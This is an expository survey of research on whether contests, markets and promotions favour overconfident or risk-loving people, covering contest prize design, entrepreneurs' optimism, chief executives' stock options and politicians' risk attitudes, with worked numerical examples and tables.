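Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and bet against each other on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. In each round, they divide all their money between heads and tails, then split the pot in proportion to how much each bet on the side that came up. One investor knows the odds and bets 60 percent of her money on heads. The other believes that heads will come up 80 percent of the time and bets 80 percent on it. After six heads and four tails, the accurate investor has 74 percent of the money. After 60 heads and 40 tails, she has practically all of it.

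The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that a market of this kind selects investors by how they bet, even if their beliefs are wrong. An investor who thinks the chance of heads is 80 percent but cautiously bets only 60 percent on it does as well as the accurate investor. One who knows the odds but bets 80 percent because she likes risk loses nearly everything. In later work, they also let investors choose how much to save. If investors are equally patient, can bet on every possible event, and have a total wealth that stays within bounds, their survival depends on the accuracy of their beliefs and not on their appetite for risk. If they can't bet on some events, investors with mistaken beliefs may survive.

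Many economists had argued that mistaken traders would lose money until they disappeared. Bradford De Long and three co-authors objected in 1991 that traders who underestimate the risk of shares hold more of them, and that shares earn more on average than safe assets. Such traders can therefore become richer than accurate traders who are just as risk-averse. Their model assumes that the mistaken traders do not affect prices.

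A mistaken belief can survive repeated bets if it offsets too much caution. Suppose two cautious investors bet on the coin that pays even money, each staking a quarter of what they believe to be the Kelly fraction. The accurate one stakes 5 percent of her money each round and typically has 2.4 times her starting money after 100 rounds. The other believes that he will win 80 percent of the time, so he stakes 15 percent and typically ends with 6.6 times his starting money. If he were not cautious, he would stake 60 percent and typically be left with 0.02 percent of his starting money. Repetition eliminates people who stake far too much, but people who stake too little also fall behind.

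### Penalties for coming last

An organiser who can't wait for many rounds can change the payoff for each place. Gilpatric (2009) argues in *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks* that winner-take-all contests encourage risk-taking, which is wasteful if the organiser values everyone's output. He finds that combining a prize for first place with a penalty for last place lets the organiser control effort and risk separately.

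In the three-person contest of Andersson and colleagues, buying spread raised a student's chances of coming first and of coming last by the same amount. Two ways of dividing 360 kroner show what the penalty does:

| Payment for 1st, 2nd and 3rd place (kroner) | Value of 10 points of spread, before its cost | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 10 | 360 |
| 300, 120, −60 | 0 | 360 |

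Extra effort makes a student more likely to come first and less likely to come last, so its value depends on the gap between the first-place and last-place payments, which is the same in both rows. The value of spread depends on the middle payment. In the second row, that payment is halfway between the other two, so a student with more spread loses as much by coming last more often as she gains by coming first more often. Gilpatric notes that an organiser may want some risk-taking, for example in research, and can then adjust the payments to encourage it.

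Paying the worst performer can encourage risk-taking. Suppose the prizes are 90, 30 and 0, and the organiser moves 30 from first place to last. The prizes are now 60, 30 and 30. This is a winner-take-all contest, even though the prizes are more equal than before, because everybody receives 30 for certain and the remaining 30 goes to the winner. Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) find in *Winning ways* that risk-taking depends on how much more each place pays than last place. In their model, winner-take-all produces the widest spread of results, and a contest in which everyone except the worst performer wins the same prize produces the narrowest. In an experiment, participants built their own distributions of results, and their choices mostly agreed with the model.

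Penalties can also raise effort. *Strive to be First or Avoid Being Last* (2015) found in a laboratory experiment that incentives at both the top and the bottom produced the most effort, especially in larger groups. *Carrots and Sticks* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2012) shows that, depending on how ability varies among contestants, punishing the worst performers can produce more effort than rewarding the best, even when punishment is costly.

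However, a penalty that discourages most contestants from gambling can make the winner more likely to be someone who enjoys risk. Suppose nine of ten managers play safe because of the penalty, while the tenth enjoys risk and doubles the spread of his results. He comes first about 24 percent of the time, like the manager who misjudged his risks in the contest for chief executive. If all ten gambled, he would win 10 percent of the time.

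The tenth manager also comes last 24 percent of the time, so a firm can weed him out by dismissing whoever comes last in each round. If it does this while paying the winner a bonus, he keeps his job through five rounds against nine cautious managers only 25 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for each cautious manager who starts with him. The penalty works because it removes him from the contest and the firm applies it repeatedly.

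### Sharper competition and effort

Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, find that when contestants are identical and each extra unit of effort is harder than the one before, making the prizes more unequal, adding contestants or scaling up the contest always discourages effort. Organisers often accept gambling because they believe the opposite, that a large first prize makes people work harder. Fang, Noe and Strack argue that softer grading curves and less competitive promotion can increase output as well as equality.

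Their result comes from an all-pay auction in which the bids are efforts. Nobody gains on average, so if three contestants compete for 900, each spends an average of 300 on effort. Winner-take-all makes contestants' efforts vary more, because only the highest effort wins anything. If the cost is the square of the effort, this variation raises the average cost. Always making an effort of 10 costs 100, while alternating between 0 and 20 costs 200 on average. Contestants who spend an average of 300 therefore make less effort on average when their efforts vary more.

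Kim and colleagues also let contestants gamble. After choosing an effort, each can add any amount of luck that averages zero, as long as the result is not negative. The table gives average effort for the contest with three people and 900 in prizes. In the last row, cost is proportional to the square root of effort, so each extra unit of effort costs less than the one before. An effort of 30 costs 900 in every row.

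| Cost of each extra unit of effort | Can contestants gamble? | 900 for first place | 450 each for first and second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | No | 15.0 | 16.7 |
| Rises | Yes | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Falls | Yes or no | 6.0 | 4.0 |

When each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, contestants who can gamble don't vary their effort, because they can vary their results at no cost by adding luck. They all make the same effort under both prize rules, and winner-take-all only spreads out their results. When each extra unit costs less than the last, varying effort costs less than adding luck, so nobody gambles and winner-take-all produces more effort. Kim and colleagues prove that no other division of the prizes produces more effort than winner-take-all in either case, or when the cost of an extra unit rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. In *Distributional Competition*, Whitmeyer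 (2026) instead assigns a cost to the whole distribution of results and finds that, for a broad class of costs, more unequal prizes raise average results and make them riskier.

Winner-take-all's advantage depends on gambling being free. Kim and colleagues note that if gambling has even a small cost of its own and the cost of effort rises, winner-take-all produces the least effort and rewarding everyone except the worst performer produces the most. An organiser who dislikes variable results may also prefer to share the prizes.

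Risk-averse contestants give the organiser another reason to split the prize. In *Optimality of winner-take-all contests*, Liu and Treich compare one large prize with several smaller ones, each awarded by a separate lottery based on the same effort. Both designs produce the same effort when contestants are risk-neutral, but several prizes produce more when contestants are risk-averse and prudent. Two people as cautious as Emil would each spend 19 to compete for 100, and 23 to compete for two separate prizes of 50. If Emil competes with the risk-neutral Dora, he has a 40 percent chance of winning a single prize and a 47 percent chance of winning each part of a split one. In this case, splitting the prize both increases effort and reduces the advantage of a greater risk appetite.

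### When effort and judgment conflict

The cost of effort therefore determines whether an organiser has to choose between eliciting effort and selecting people with good judgment. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the last and gambling is free, flatter prizes reduce gambling without reducing average effort. If each extra unit costs less than the last, flatter prizes reduce effort too. Fang and Noe found that selection follows ability more closely when contestants gamble less, so in this second case the organiser has to give up some effort to learn more about the contestants. Kim and colleagues study contestants who are all equally able, and leave selection for ability to future research.

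There is a second conflict if only the best result matters. In the table's middle row, the best of the three results averages 22 under winner-take-all and 16.5 when two people share the prize, although average effort is the same. Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, model contestants who each run a project whose value moves up and down at random until they stop it or it reaches zero. Suppose ten projects start at 100 and lose 1 on average over every 100 days, with a standard deviation of 10. The equilibrium results are as follows:

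| Prize rule | Average final value | Best final value |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 47 | 166 on average |
| Everyone but the worst shares the prize equally | 98 | Never above 105 |

Someone buying a single design would choose winner-take-all and ignore the other nine projects. Someone looking for a fund manager would learn little from the 166, because all ten contestants kept gambling on a losing project and the winner was the luckiest. *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024) reports an experiment in which people paid by contest took this kind of risk under every set of conditions, although continuing lost money on average.

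Winner-take-all contests can also be a poor choice for an organiser who cares only about results. Suzuki (2010) finds that contestants can take so much risk in them that they solve a problem more slowly than they would under milder competition.

### When nobody sets the rules

In a war or a race between firms for a market, there may be nobody who can fine the worst performer, draw lots among a shortlist or divide the prize. The rivals could agree to share the prize, but the winner needs a reason to keep the agreement. The winner may have one if the rivals will meet again, but a winner with a decisive advantage has nothing to fear from breaking the agreement unless somebody made it enforceable beforehand.

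Ruin is a penalty for coming last, but it discourages gambling only if it is worse than an ordinary defeat. A firm with other profitable business has more to lose by going bankrupt than by coming second. But if a contestant expects any defeat to cost it everything it owns, ruin is no worse than coming second, so the penalty disappears in the contests where rivals most need to be careful. Lenders and shareholders can partly make up for this by refusing to finance a gamble, if they would bear the loss and can see what the firm is doing.

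Repeated contests can weed out gamblers without an organiser, but the effect depends on how much damage a loss does. In the simulation of war by Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, boldness was an advantage over many rounds only when wars did little damage to those fighting them. A contest for a decisive advantage has only one final round, so any weeding out must happen before it. A state or firm that had to risk its existence ten times to reach that round is probably not a habitual gambler, unless there were a great many contestants at the start. If a single lucky bet was enough to get there, the contest has not weeded out gamblers.

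## Are entrepreneurs, and the successful ones among them, overconfident?

The market for new companies resembles a contest with very many entrants. Many firms close or change hands within a few years, and a few make their founders very rich. To learn whether this contest favours overconfident people, researchers would have to compare founders with everyone else, and successful founders with those who fail, but most studies make only the first comparison.

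### What new owners think of their odds

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) surveyed 2,994 Americans who had become business owners about a year earlier, most by starting a firm and the rest mainly by buying one. On average, the owners rated their own chances of success at 8.1 out of 10 and those of "any business like yours" at 5.9. A third rated their own chances at 10 out of 10. About 68 percent thought their odds were better than those of similar firms, and 5 percent thought they were worse.

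Earlier studies found that 50 to 71 percent of new firms closed or changed hands within five years. This is a rough measure of failure, because some owners sell at a profit. Comparing owners' answers about their own firms with their answers about similar firms avoids this problem, since they presumably meant the same thing by success in both.

The owners' optimism also had little to do with their prospects. Cooper and colleagues found that nine factors linked to success in earlier research, such as education, previous ownership and starting capital, together explained about 1 percent of the variation in the owners' stated odds. Badly prepared owners were about as optimistic as well-prepared ones.

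However, the owners had already committed themselves when they answered. Half had invested at least $20,000, and half worked 60 hours a week or more. People tend to exaggerate the merits of an option once they have chosen it, and Cooper and colleagues think this explains much of the optimism. Psychologists have observed the same tendency in job seekers and racetrack bettors. If Cooper and colleagues are right, the survey measures how owners feel after starting a firm and doesn't explain why they started one.

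Dawson and colleagues (2014) found that people who moved into self-employment were already optimistic about their future before the move, which suggests that self-employment does not cause all of their optimism. Arabsheibani and colleagues (2000) compared Britons' financial forecasts with what happened to them between 1990 and 1996. Among the self-employed, people who expected to do better and did worse outnumbered those who made the opposite mistake by 4.6 to 1. The ratio for employees was 2.9 to 1, so they were also too optimistic, but less so.

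Cassar (2010) found a smaller bias among Americans whose planned businesses had opened. About 62 percent had overestimated their first-year sales, and 46 percent had overestimated how many people they would employ. Without bias, both figures would be near 50 percent. But these founders also overestimated the chance that their business would open, and the sales figures leave out people whose businesses never opened.

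### Optimistic founders without an optimistic population

Founders can be too optimistic as a group even if people in general are not. *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2012) explains how this can happen when people's judgment is fallible but unbiased. Suppose 600 people each have an idea for a firm, and the true chance of success is 20 percent for 200 of them, 40 percent for another 200 and 60 percent for the rest. Each person is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate their chance by 20 points. Those who put their chance above 50 percent start the firm, so every founder has overestimated.

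In a hypothetical example, 200 people start firms and 400 stay out. The founders put their chances of success at 70 percent on average, but the true figure is 50 percent. Those who stay out put theirs at 25 percent, but the true figure is 35 percent. Estimates across all 600 people are right on average, but a researcher who surveyed only the founders would find that they overestimate their chances by 20 points. In Roll's account, the same selection makes takeover bidders look overconfident.

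Like the winner of an oil lease auction, these founders have overestimated one prize, but they may not habitually overrate themselves. To test whether overconfidence is a trait, researchers therefore have to measure founders' beliefs about something other than their own firm.

Starting a firm that will probably fail can also be a good decision. Manso (2016) treats a start-up as an experiment that the founder can abandon. Suppose a woman earns $50,000 a year. If she starts a firm, she earns $20,000 in the first year and then has a one-in-five chance of earning $80,000 a year for the next ten years. If the firm does badly, she goes back to her old job. The attempt costs her $30,000 in the first year and earns her an extra $60,000 on average over the next ten, so it is worthwhile even though it fails four times in five. If failure instead left her earning $40,000 a year for those ten years,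 she would lose $50,000 on average by trying.

High failure rates therefore don't prove that founders misjudged the odds. But Manso's argument explains only why people start firms, not why Cooper's owners rated their chances so highly. A founder who knew she was running an experiment that would probably fail would put her chances at 2 out of 10, not 8 or 10.

### Experiments on excess entry

A laboratory experiment can separate love of risk from belief in one's own skill. In Camerer and Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), people decided whether to enter a market with room for only a few of them. The best-ranked entrants shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If there was room for four, nine entrants would break even as a group, and ten or more would lose money overall.

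In some rounds of Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, chance determined the ranking, and in others it depended on skill, such as the answers to a quiz. More people entered when skill mattered. Since the same people faced the same payoffs in both kinds of round, a taste for risk cannot explain the difference. Entry was highest among people who had volunteered after hearing that skill would affect their earnings. They seem to have considered their own skill and forgotten that the others had volunteered for the same reason, a mistake that Camerer and Lovallo call reference group neglect.

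In later experiments by Moore and Cain (2007) and others, too many people entered contests that looked easy and too few entered contests that looked hard. This fits Moore and Healy's finding that people overrate their rank on easy tasks and underrate it on hard ones. If entrepreneurs behave the same way, too many would open cafés, for example, and perhaps too few would start chip companies.

Some of the extra entry may not come from false beliefs. Heath and Tversky showed in 1991 that people prefer a bet on a subject they feel competent in to an equally good bet on chance. Someone with this preference would enter more often in the skill rounds even if she knew exactly where she ranked.

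### Founders compared with managers and employees

The participants in these experiments were not business founders. *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty* (Holm, Opper and Nee, 2013) tested the heads of 700 private firms near Shanghai, 78 percent of whom had founded or co-founded the firm, and 200 local people of similar age and sex. Each person worked through lists of ten choices in which a riskier option became steadily more attractive compared with a safer one. The table shows the average point on the list at which people switched to the riskier option, so a lower number means more boldness.

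| Riskier option | Heads of firms | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| A gamble with known odds, instead of a milder gamble | 5.98 | 5.77 |
| A gamble with known odds, instead of a sure sum | 5.86 | 5.30 |
| A gamble with unknown odds, instead of a sure sum | 6.25 | 6.11 |
| A quiz contest against one rival, instead of a fixed rate per answer | 6.21 | 6.39 |
| A quiz contest against three rivals, instead of a fixed rate per answer | 6.10 | 6.76 |

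The heads of firms were no more willing to gamble than other people. They were significantly more cautious in the second row, but this difference disappeared when Holm and colleagues controlled for income, education and family background. The only contest they entered more readily was the one against three rivals, which paid the winner 50 yuan per correct answer and the others 5. The difference was about 3 yuan per correct answer, and it became clearer after the researchers controlled for background.

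Overconfidence does not explain this either. The heads of firms expected 48.1 percent of the other participants to beat them in the quiz, and the control group expected 48.9 percent. Holm and colleagues conclude that entrepreneurs like competition for its own sake. A quiz is very different from running a firm, but an unrelated task can reveal a general tendency to overrate oneself, and this one did not.

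Kerr, Kerr and Dalton (2019), in *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members*, found larger differences among 999 people who worked in one group of shared office buildings in Boston, Cambridge and St Louis. Respondents rated their enjoyment of risk, and chose between a $5 gift card and a ticket in a draw for $2,000, worth $2 on average. Compared with employees who had never filed a patent, founders scored 22 to 41 percent higher on the three measures, and leaders who had not founded their firm scored 13 to 24 percent higher.

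Founders differed from these hired leaders more in how they described themselves than in whether they chose the draw. Kerr and colleagues suggest that some founders describe themselves as risk-takers because people expect it of them. Founders were also more confident than the other groups in their ability to get things done, but the survey did not test whether that confidence was justified, so it does not show that they were overconfident.

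How risk-tolerant entrepreneurs appear depends on how risk tolerance is measured. The Dutch study *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2016) compared 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 employees. Entrepreneurs rated themselves the most willing to take risks, followed by managers and then employees. But when participants chose between sure sums and a 50% chance of €300, with a few paid according to their choices, entrepreneurs took no more risk than managers. Both groups took more risk than employees.

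Entrepreneurs were, however, less loss-averse than both groups. Loss aversion is the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys a gain of the same size. Koudstaal and colleagues measured it by offering an even chance of winning €6 or losing an amount between €1 and €10, and entrepreneurs accepted larger possible losses. A second experiment with 1,931 people gave the same result. The usual gambles don't measure this form of risk appetite because they offer only gains. Lower loss aversion suits people who have to put up their own money, but entrepreneurs may have become used to losses after starting a firm.

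Whether entrepreneurs appear overconfident again depends on the comparison group. In *Are entrepreneurs more optimistic and overconfident than managers*, Koudstaal, Sloof and Van Praag (2015) studied 2,058 participants using tasks that paid for accuracy. They found entrepreneurs and managers equally overconfident, and both more so than employees. In *Optimism and Overconfidence of Strategic Decision Makers*, Chochoiek, Rosendahl Huber and Sloof (2025) surveyed 2,404 people and found that entrepreneurs and managers were both more optimistic than employees.

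Some of this optimism is unrelated to business. Puri and Robinson (2013) found that entrepreneurs expect to live about two years longer than other people, after allowing for differences in death rates linked to smoking, race and education. Unbiased errors in judging a business idea would not produce this difference.

People who start firms are therefore more optimistic than employees on average, and probably more overconfident, though fallible judgment and the wish to justify a decision account for some of what surveys find. The evidence that they like risk is weaker, except for their greater tolerance of losses. Managers show most of the same difference from employees, so entrepreneurs are not a special group. But managers have usually won promotion over colleagues, so they may not be a neutral comparison.

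### Founders who succeed

If the market selected strongly for any of these traits, that trait should be more common among founders of older firms, because many founders without it would have dropped out. But Holm and colleagues found that founders and chief executives with more than 15 years in business made much the same choices as those with less than five. Selection and experience could have had opposite effects that cancelled out, but that would be a coincidence. The sample left out firms younger than three years, so it cannot show what happens in those early years, when many firms close.

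Several studies have found that successful founders are bolder. In some cases the difference in loss aversion grew when Koudstaal and colleagues looked only at more successful entrepreneurs, such as those with higher incomes or more employees. Kerr and colleagues found that leaders of firms that had raised over $250,000 of venture capital were more risk-tolerant, as were people who had founded more than one firm. *Psychometric refinement and validation of the Entrepreneurial Personality Inventory* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that links risk-taking and belief in one's own abilities both to being an entrepreneur and to performing well as one.

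A weakness of all these comparisons is that success may have come first. Someone with a high income can afford to lose €10, and someone whose gamble paid off may be readier to take another. *Explaining Entrepreneurial Status and Success from Personality* (2015) links risk-taking to success in mature firms but not in young ones, where a founder's need for autonomy mattered more. This is consistent with success making founders bolder, but risk-taking could also become more useful as a firm matures.

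*The impact of founder personalities on startup success* (2023) uses data on 21,187 start-ups and reports that successful founders are more adventurous, more energetic and less modest. Modesty here means not wanting to be the centre of attention. A founder can love attention and still judge her chances of success accurately, so low modesty isn't a measure of overconfidence.

The few studies that compare founders' optimism with their results find that more optimistic founders do worse. De Meza, Dawson and colleagues (2019), in *Curb your enthusiasm*, measured the optimism of Britons while they were still employees. Those who were more optimistic than average later earned about 30 percent less from their businesses than those who were less optimistic. Hmieleski and Baron (2009) found that firms led by more optimistic founders grew more slowly. One reason may be that optimists go ahead with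 weaker ideas. Suppose two equally skilled people each start a firm when they expect it to earn more than their job, but one overestimates the earnings from every idea by a third. He will start firms that the other would reject, so his firms will earn less on average than the other's, even if he runs them just as well.

Koudstaal, Sloof and Van Praag found that optimism was more closely related to success among managers than among entrepreneurs, and that the average entrepreneur was no more optimistic than a successful manager.

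Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. *I think I can, I think I can*, a study of population surveys in 18 countries, found that the best predictor of starting a business was a person's belief that she had the necessary skills. New firms were less likely to survive in countries where this belief was more common. The paper *Overconfidence* proposes that most founders are overconfident and that this is why most of them fail. But within a country, confident founders may do better than doubtful ones even if the country has too many start-ups.

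### Failed firms drop out of view

Failed companies, like failed laboratories, are hard for researchers to find. Suppose 1,000 founders choose a bold strategy and 1,000 a cautious one, with these results:

| | Bold firms | Cautious firms |
|---|---|---|
| Became large, worth 10 each | 100 | 50 |
| Stayed small, worth 2 each | 100 | 750 |
| Failed, worth nothing | 800 | 200 |
| Average value of surviving firms | 6.0 | 2.5 |
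| Average value of all firms | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Someone who studied only the surviving firms would conclude that boldness more than doubles a firm's value, when it lowers that value by 40 percent. Denrell (2003) pointed out that people who learn only from survivors become too optimistic about risky choices. Would-be founders read about the same survivors, so their inflated estimates could come from reasoning sensibly about a biased sample.

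Missing data on failures distorts how valuable boldness seems, but the contest in the example still favours it. Bold founders are half of those who start and two thirds of those who end up with large firms. To detect this, a researcher needs to know how many founders were bold at the start, and such records are rare for start-ups.

*Career Lotto* (Grove, Jetter and Papps, 2018) followed 13,447 tennis players born between 1977 and 1986 from their junior rankings at age 13 onwards, including those who gave up. One percent of the players earned almost half the prize money. Teenagers were more likely to continue if their likely earnings were high on average and varied little, as one would expect of cautious people. But they also continued more often when they had a tiny chance of enormous earnings. Without that chance, boys would have been 23 percent less likely to continue, and girls 5 percent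 less likely.

The jackpot appealed most to low-ranked players, who had little hope of winning it. Tennis therefore seems to attract people who like long shots but to make few of them champions, because a weak player rarely beats a strong one by luck. Luck probably matters more in business, so such people have a better chance of reaching the top there.

The studies of founders' optimism cannot settle whether the most successful founders tend to be overconfident. They measure earnings and growth across hundreds of ordinary firms, where more optimistic founders seem to do worse on average. But when many people compete, a trait that lowers the average result can still be common among the few most successful, as Dekel and Scotchmer's model shows. Nobody appears to have measured the confidence of a large group of founders before they started and then followed them until a few had built enormous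 companies.

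## Are chief executives, politicians and military victors overconfident or risk-tolerant?

Researchers can study people who won a top job more easily than failed founders, because companies, parliaments and states keep better records of their leaders. Studies have found that chief executives and politicians are bolder than the average citizen. But most studies measured these leaders after they had won, when success might already have changed them, and compared them with people who had never competed for the job.

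### Chief executives who hold on to their options

Researchers usually judge a chief executive's confidence from her stock options, which are rights to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. Malmendier and Tate introduced this method in 2005 and describe it in *Behavioral CEOs* (2015). An option typically lasts ten years, and the executive can use it after about four. If the fixed price is $100 and the shares trade at $140, she can make $40 by using the option and selling the share. A cautious executive should do so early, because her job already ties her fortunes to the company and she may not sell the option or bet against the shares. Malmendier and Tate class a chief executive as overconfident if she ever kept an option into its last year when the shares were already at least 40 percent above the fixed price.

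By this measure, about 20 percent of chief executives in a sample of large American companies from 1980 to 1994 were overconfident. In later data on the S&P 1500, a broad list of American companies, about 40 percent were.

The measure can't separate overconfidence from risk appetite. Suppose the shares, now at $140, will be at either $170 or $110 in a year, with even odds. Waiting then pays $70 or $10, which averages the same $40 that the executive could have today. If she values money by its square root, she should wait only if the chance of the higher price is above 61 percent. She will wait if she wrongly believes the chance is 65 percent, but so will an executive who knows the odds are even and likes the gamble. Anna and Ben differed in the same way when they entered the tournament.

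*What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) lists reasons other than overconfidence for an executive to delay exercising stock options. She may want to postpone tax, may have offset the risk elsewhere, may know that the shares are undervalued, or may have a board that forbids her to sell. Malmendier and Tate tested whether inside knowledge explained their results and concluded that it did not.

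An executive with many options also has more chances to keep one too long. If every batch has an independent 10 percent chance of reaching its last year for reasons unrelated to overconfidence, the measure wrongly labels as overconfident 10 percent of executives with one batch and 41 percent of those with five. Companies granted far more options in the late 1990s than before, which may explain much of the rise from 20 to 40 percent. Malmendier and Tate raise this possibility, and also suggest that the long rise in share prices after 1987 may have made chief executives overconfident, in which case success came before overconfidence. Two sets of filings that should have identified the same people agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.56.

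The measure also requires some success. Companies normally set an option's fixed price at the share price on the day they grant it, so the shares must rise by at least 40 percent before the executive can count as overconfident. An executive who badly overrates a failing company therefore never counts. Kaplan and colleagues found no significant difference in the value of the two groups' options in their own small sample, but in general the requirement makes it harder to learn whether overconfident executives do well.

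The measure does seem to capture something real. Chief executives who keep their options too long make more takeovers, particularly of companies in unrelated industries, and investors react worse to the announcements, as expected under Roll's hubris hypothesis. But a figure of 40 percent cannot show that chief executives are more overconfident than other people, because few people outside boardrooms hold such options, leaving no natural comparison group.

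### Personality tests

In *Managerial Attitudes and Corporate Actions*, Graham, Harvey and Puri (2013) gave standard psychological tests to serving chief executives and finance chiefs, many of whom subscribed to business magazines. The chief executives were much more risk-tolerant than people of similar age in an earlier study of the general population, and much more optimistic than the psychological norm. More risk-tolerant chief executives also made more takeovers.

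Finance chiefs are a useful comparison because they have also reached the top of a company. According to Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, where the three researchers work, 80 percent of American chief executives were "very optimistic", against 65 percent of finance chiefs. Success in general therefore doesn't explain the whole difference. But finance chiefs are specialists, and they usually haven't competed for the top job and lost. American executives in both jobs were also more optimistic than foreign ones, so national culture matters as well.

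Graham and colleagues surveyed each executive once, and they say they cannot tell whether executives brought these traits to the job or learned them there. For example, risk-tolerant chief executives were more likely to run fast-growing companies, but growth may make executives more risk-tolerant, risk-tolerant executives may choose growing companies, or boards may choose them to run such companies.

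An optimistic executive is not necessarily overconfident, since the company may really have good prospects. Between 2001 and 2011, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked finance chiefs for ranges that had an 80 percent chance of containing the stock market's return, and the actual return fell within the range only 36 percent of the time. The ranges were too narrow, a form of overconfidence called overprecision. But ordinary people do about as badly in laboratory tests, so this is weak evidence that promotion selects for overconfident people.

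### Executives before their promotion

A few studies observed people before they reached the top. Malmendier and Tate cite Banerjee, Dai and colleagues (2015), who found that overconfident senior executives were more likely than others to become chief executives. This comes close to testing the selection claim, because it compares the winners with other possible candidates and measures them before the promotion.

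The finding has two weaknesses. First, the research relied on an older form of the company data, without the dates or prices of individual options, so the researchers had to estimate how far, on average, the share price had risen above the fixed price. Rising shares can therefore make an executive look overconfident, and they may also help her get promoted. Second, boards chose overconfident chief executives when the company was likely to benefit, and they seem to have done so knowingly. Performance improved in mature companies that were changing strategy. Malmendier and Tate also cite evidence that boards are more likely to force out very optimistic or very unoptimistic chief executives than moderate ones, which agrees with Goel and Thakor's model of promotion.

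Kaplan and colleagues used a consulting firm's ratings of more than 2,600 candidates for senior jobs. The firm had interviewed each candidate for about four hours and rated them on 30 characteristics, typically before any of them became a chief executive. Of the 67 who later ran a public company, nine held their stock options too long. These nine had scored lower than the others on general ability, and on being analytical, calm under pressure, good at listening and open to criticism.

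Psychologists have found similar weaknesses in overconfident people, so Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the option measure reflects overconfidence. But a less able executive might also keep an option too long because she hasn't worked out when to use it. The consultants did not rate overconfidence, and nine people are very few. They also rated the executives before the job, while the executives made the decisions about their options after it.

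The ratings suggest that the competition for top jobs also rewards ability. Candidates for chief executive scored higher on general ability and charisma than candidates for finance chief, and the ratings helped predict who later became a chief executive. If overconfident people tend to be less able, a board that hires for ability will reject some of them.

An employer can still have good reasons to promote an overconfident person. *Overconfidence and gender gaps in career outcomes* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2024) models two workers who are equally likely to have high ability, but one overrates himself. Output depends on ability multiplied by effort, so he overestimates what his effort achieves and works harder. The extra work also gives him more experience, which makes him more productive.

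Suppose that each worker's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the overconfident worker's extra experience adds 0.2 to his productivity. An employer who always promotes the more productive worker will promote him 68 percent of the time. His ability averages 0.61 when he wins, while his colleague's averages 0.73 when she does. His experience more than makes up the difference, so the employer is right to promote him. The contest therefore favours the overconfident worker, but this result comes from a model and doesn't show that such outcomes are common.

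### Managers who compete every quarter

A more direct test comes from a chain of food and drink shops that ranks its managers every quarter and pays them a bonus that rises with their rank. The median bonus is about 36 percent of base salary in the top fifth and 13 percent in the bottom fifth, so this is a tournament with many prizes. In late 2015, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2023, *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*) asked 239 of the managers to predict which fifth of the ranking they would finish in that quarter, and offered about $22 for a correct answer. A third predicted the top fifth and only a tenth the bottom fifth. Forty-seven percent finished lower than they had predicted, and 17 percent finished higher.

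These figures don't prove overconfidence. Suppose that 80 of 100 managers each have a 25 percent chance of finishing in the top fifth and about a 19 percent chance for each of the other fifths. All 80 should predict the top fifth, and about 60 of them will be wrong. Huffman and colleagues therefore used past results to calculate what each manager should have predicted. Among the 77 managers with long enough records for their main test, 48 percent were more confident than their results justified and 21 percent were less confident.

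Feedback did not correct the mistake. Every manager receives a full table of the rankings each quarter, but those with at least two years' experience predicted correctly 35 percent of the time, and newer ones 36 percent. Huffman and colleagues attribute this partly to memory. They asked managers to recall their rank in an earlier tournament, whose results had come out about two months before, and paid for accurate answers. Those who had finished at the top remembered their rank well. The others often remembered a better rank than they had achieved, and those who did were the most likely to make overconfident predictions.

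Success did not cause this kind of overconfidence, since the best performers had nothing to misremember. Newcomers who win early and take too much credit for it become overconfident through a different process. Both processes can operate at once, so confidence measured after a contest may be too high among both winners and losers.

Huffman and colleagues also compared the predictions with results in the next two quarters, so they measured overconfidence before the outcome. Overconfident managers performed no better or worse overall. They made higher profits but received lower scores for customer service, and they were not significantly more likely to stay with the company. They tended to employ fewer assistant managers than the company recommended, which might explain both the higher profits and the worse service.

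Repeated tournaments therefore neither rewarded these managers' overconfidence nor weeded it out. This is some evidence against the selection claim, but every rank received a bonus, so the contest was not winner-take-all, and managers could stay in it without winning. Overconfidence might also have helped these people become managers, but the study can't test that because it did not include employees who had wanted the job and failed to get it.

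### Politicians

An election is closer to a winner-take-all contest than a quarterly bonus scheme is. In 2012, researchers mailed a questionnaire to the 620 members of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, and to the 512 members of four state parliaments. They received 298 replies. On a scale from 0 to 10, the politicians rated their general willingness to take risks at 6.4 on average. The average in a large survey of German households that year was 4.8.

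Compared with other people, the politicians also described themselves as more willing to take risks in driving, money, leisure, careers, health and trusting others. The differences were largest for careers and trust. When asked how much of a hypothetical lottery win they would invest, with an even chance of doubling the investment or losing half of it, they chose larger amounts than other people did.

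Some of this difference might have arisen because parliaments contain more men and more educated people, and both groups tend to take more risks. The researchers therefore matched each politician with a citizen of the same sex and education and almost the same age. The differences remained in every area, even when the comparison included only citizens who were very interested in politics. About three quarters of the politicians did not reply, however, and staff may have filled in some of the questionnaires. For particular areas such as careers, the population figures came from 2009, when people's willingness to take risks was unusually low, probably because of the financial crisis. This may exaggerate the differences in those areas, but not the difference between 6.4 and 4.8.

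The researchers think bold people choose politics, because attitudes to risk form early in life and elected politicians can lose their jobs every few years. But attitudes are not entirely fixed if a financial crisis can lower a whole country's willingness to take risks, so several years in power might make a politician bolder. Anderson and Galinsky (2006) found in experiments that a sense of power makes people more optimistic about risks and more willing to take them.

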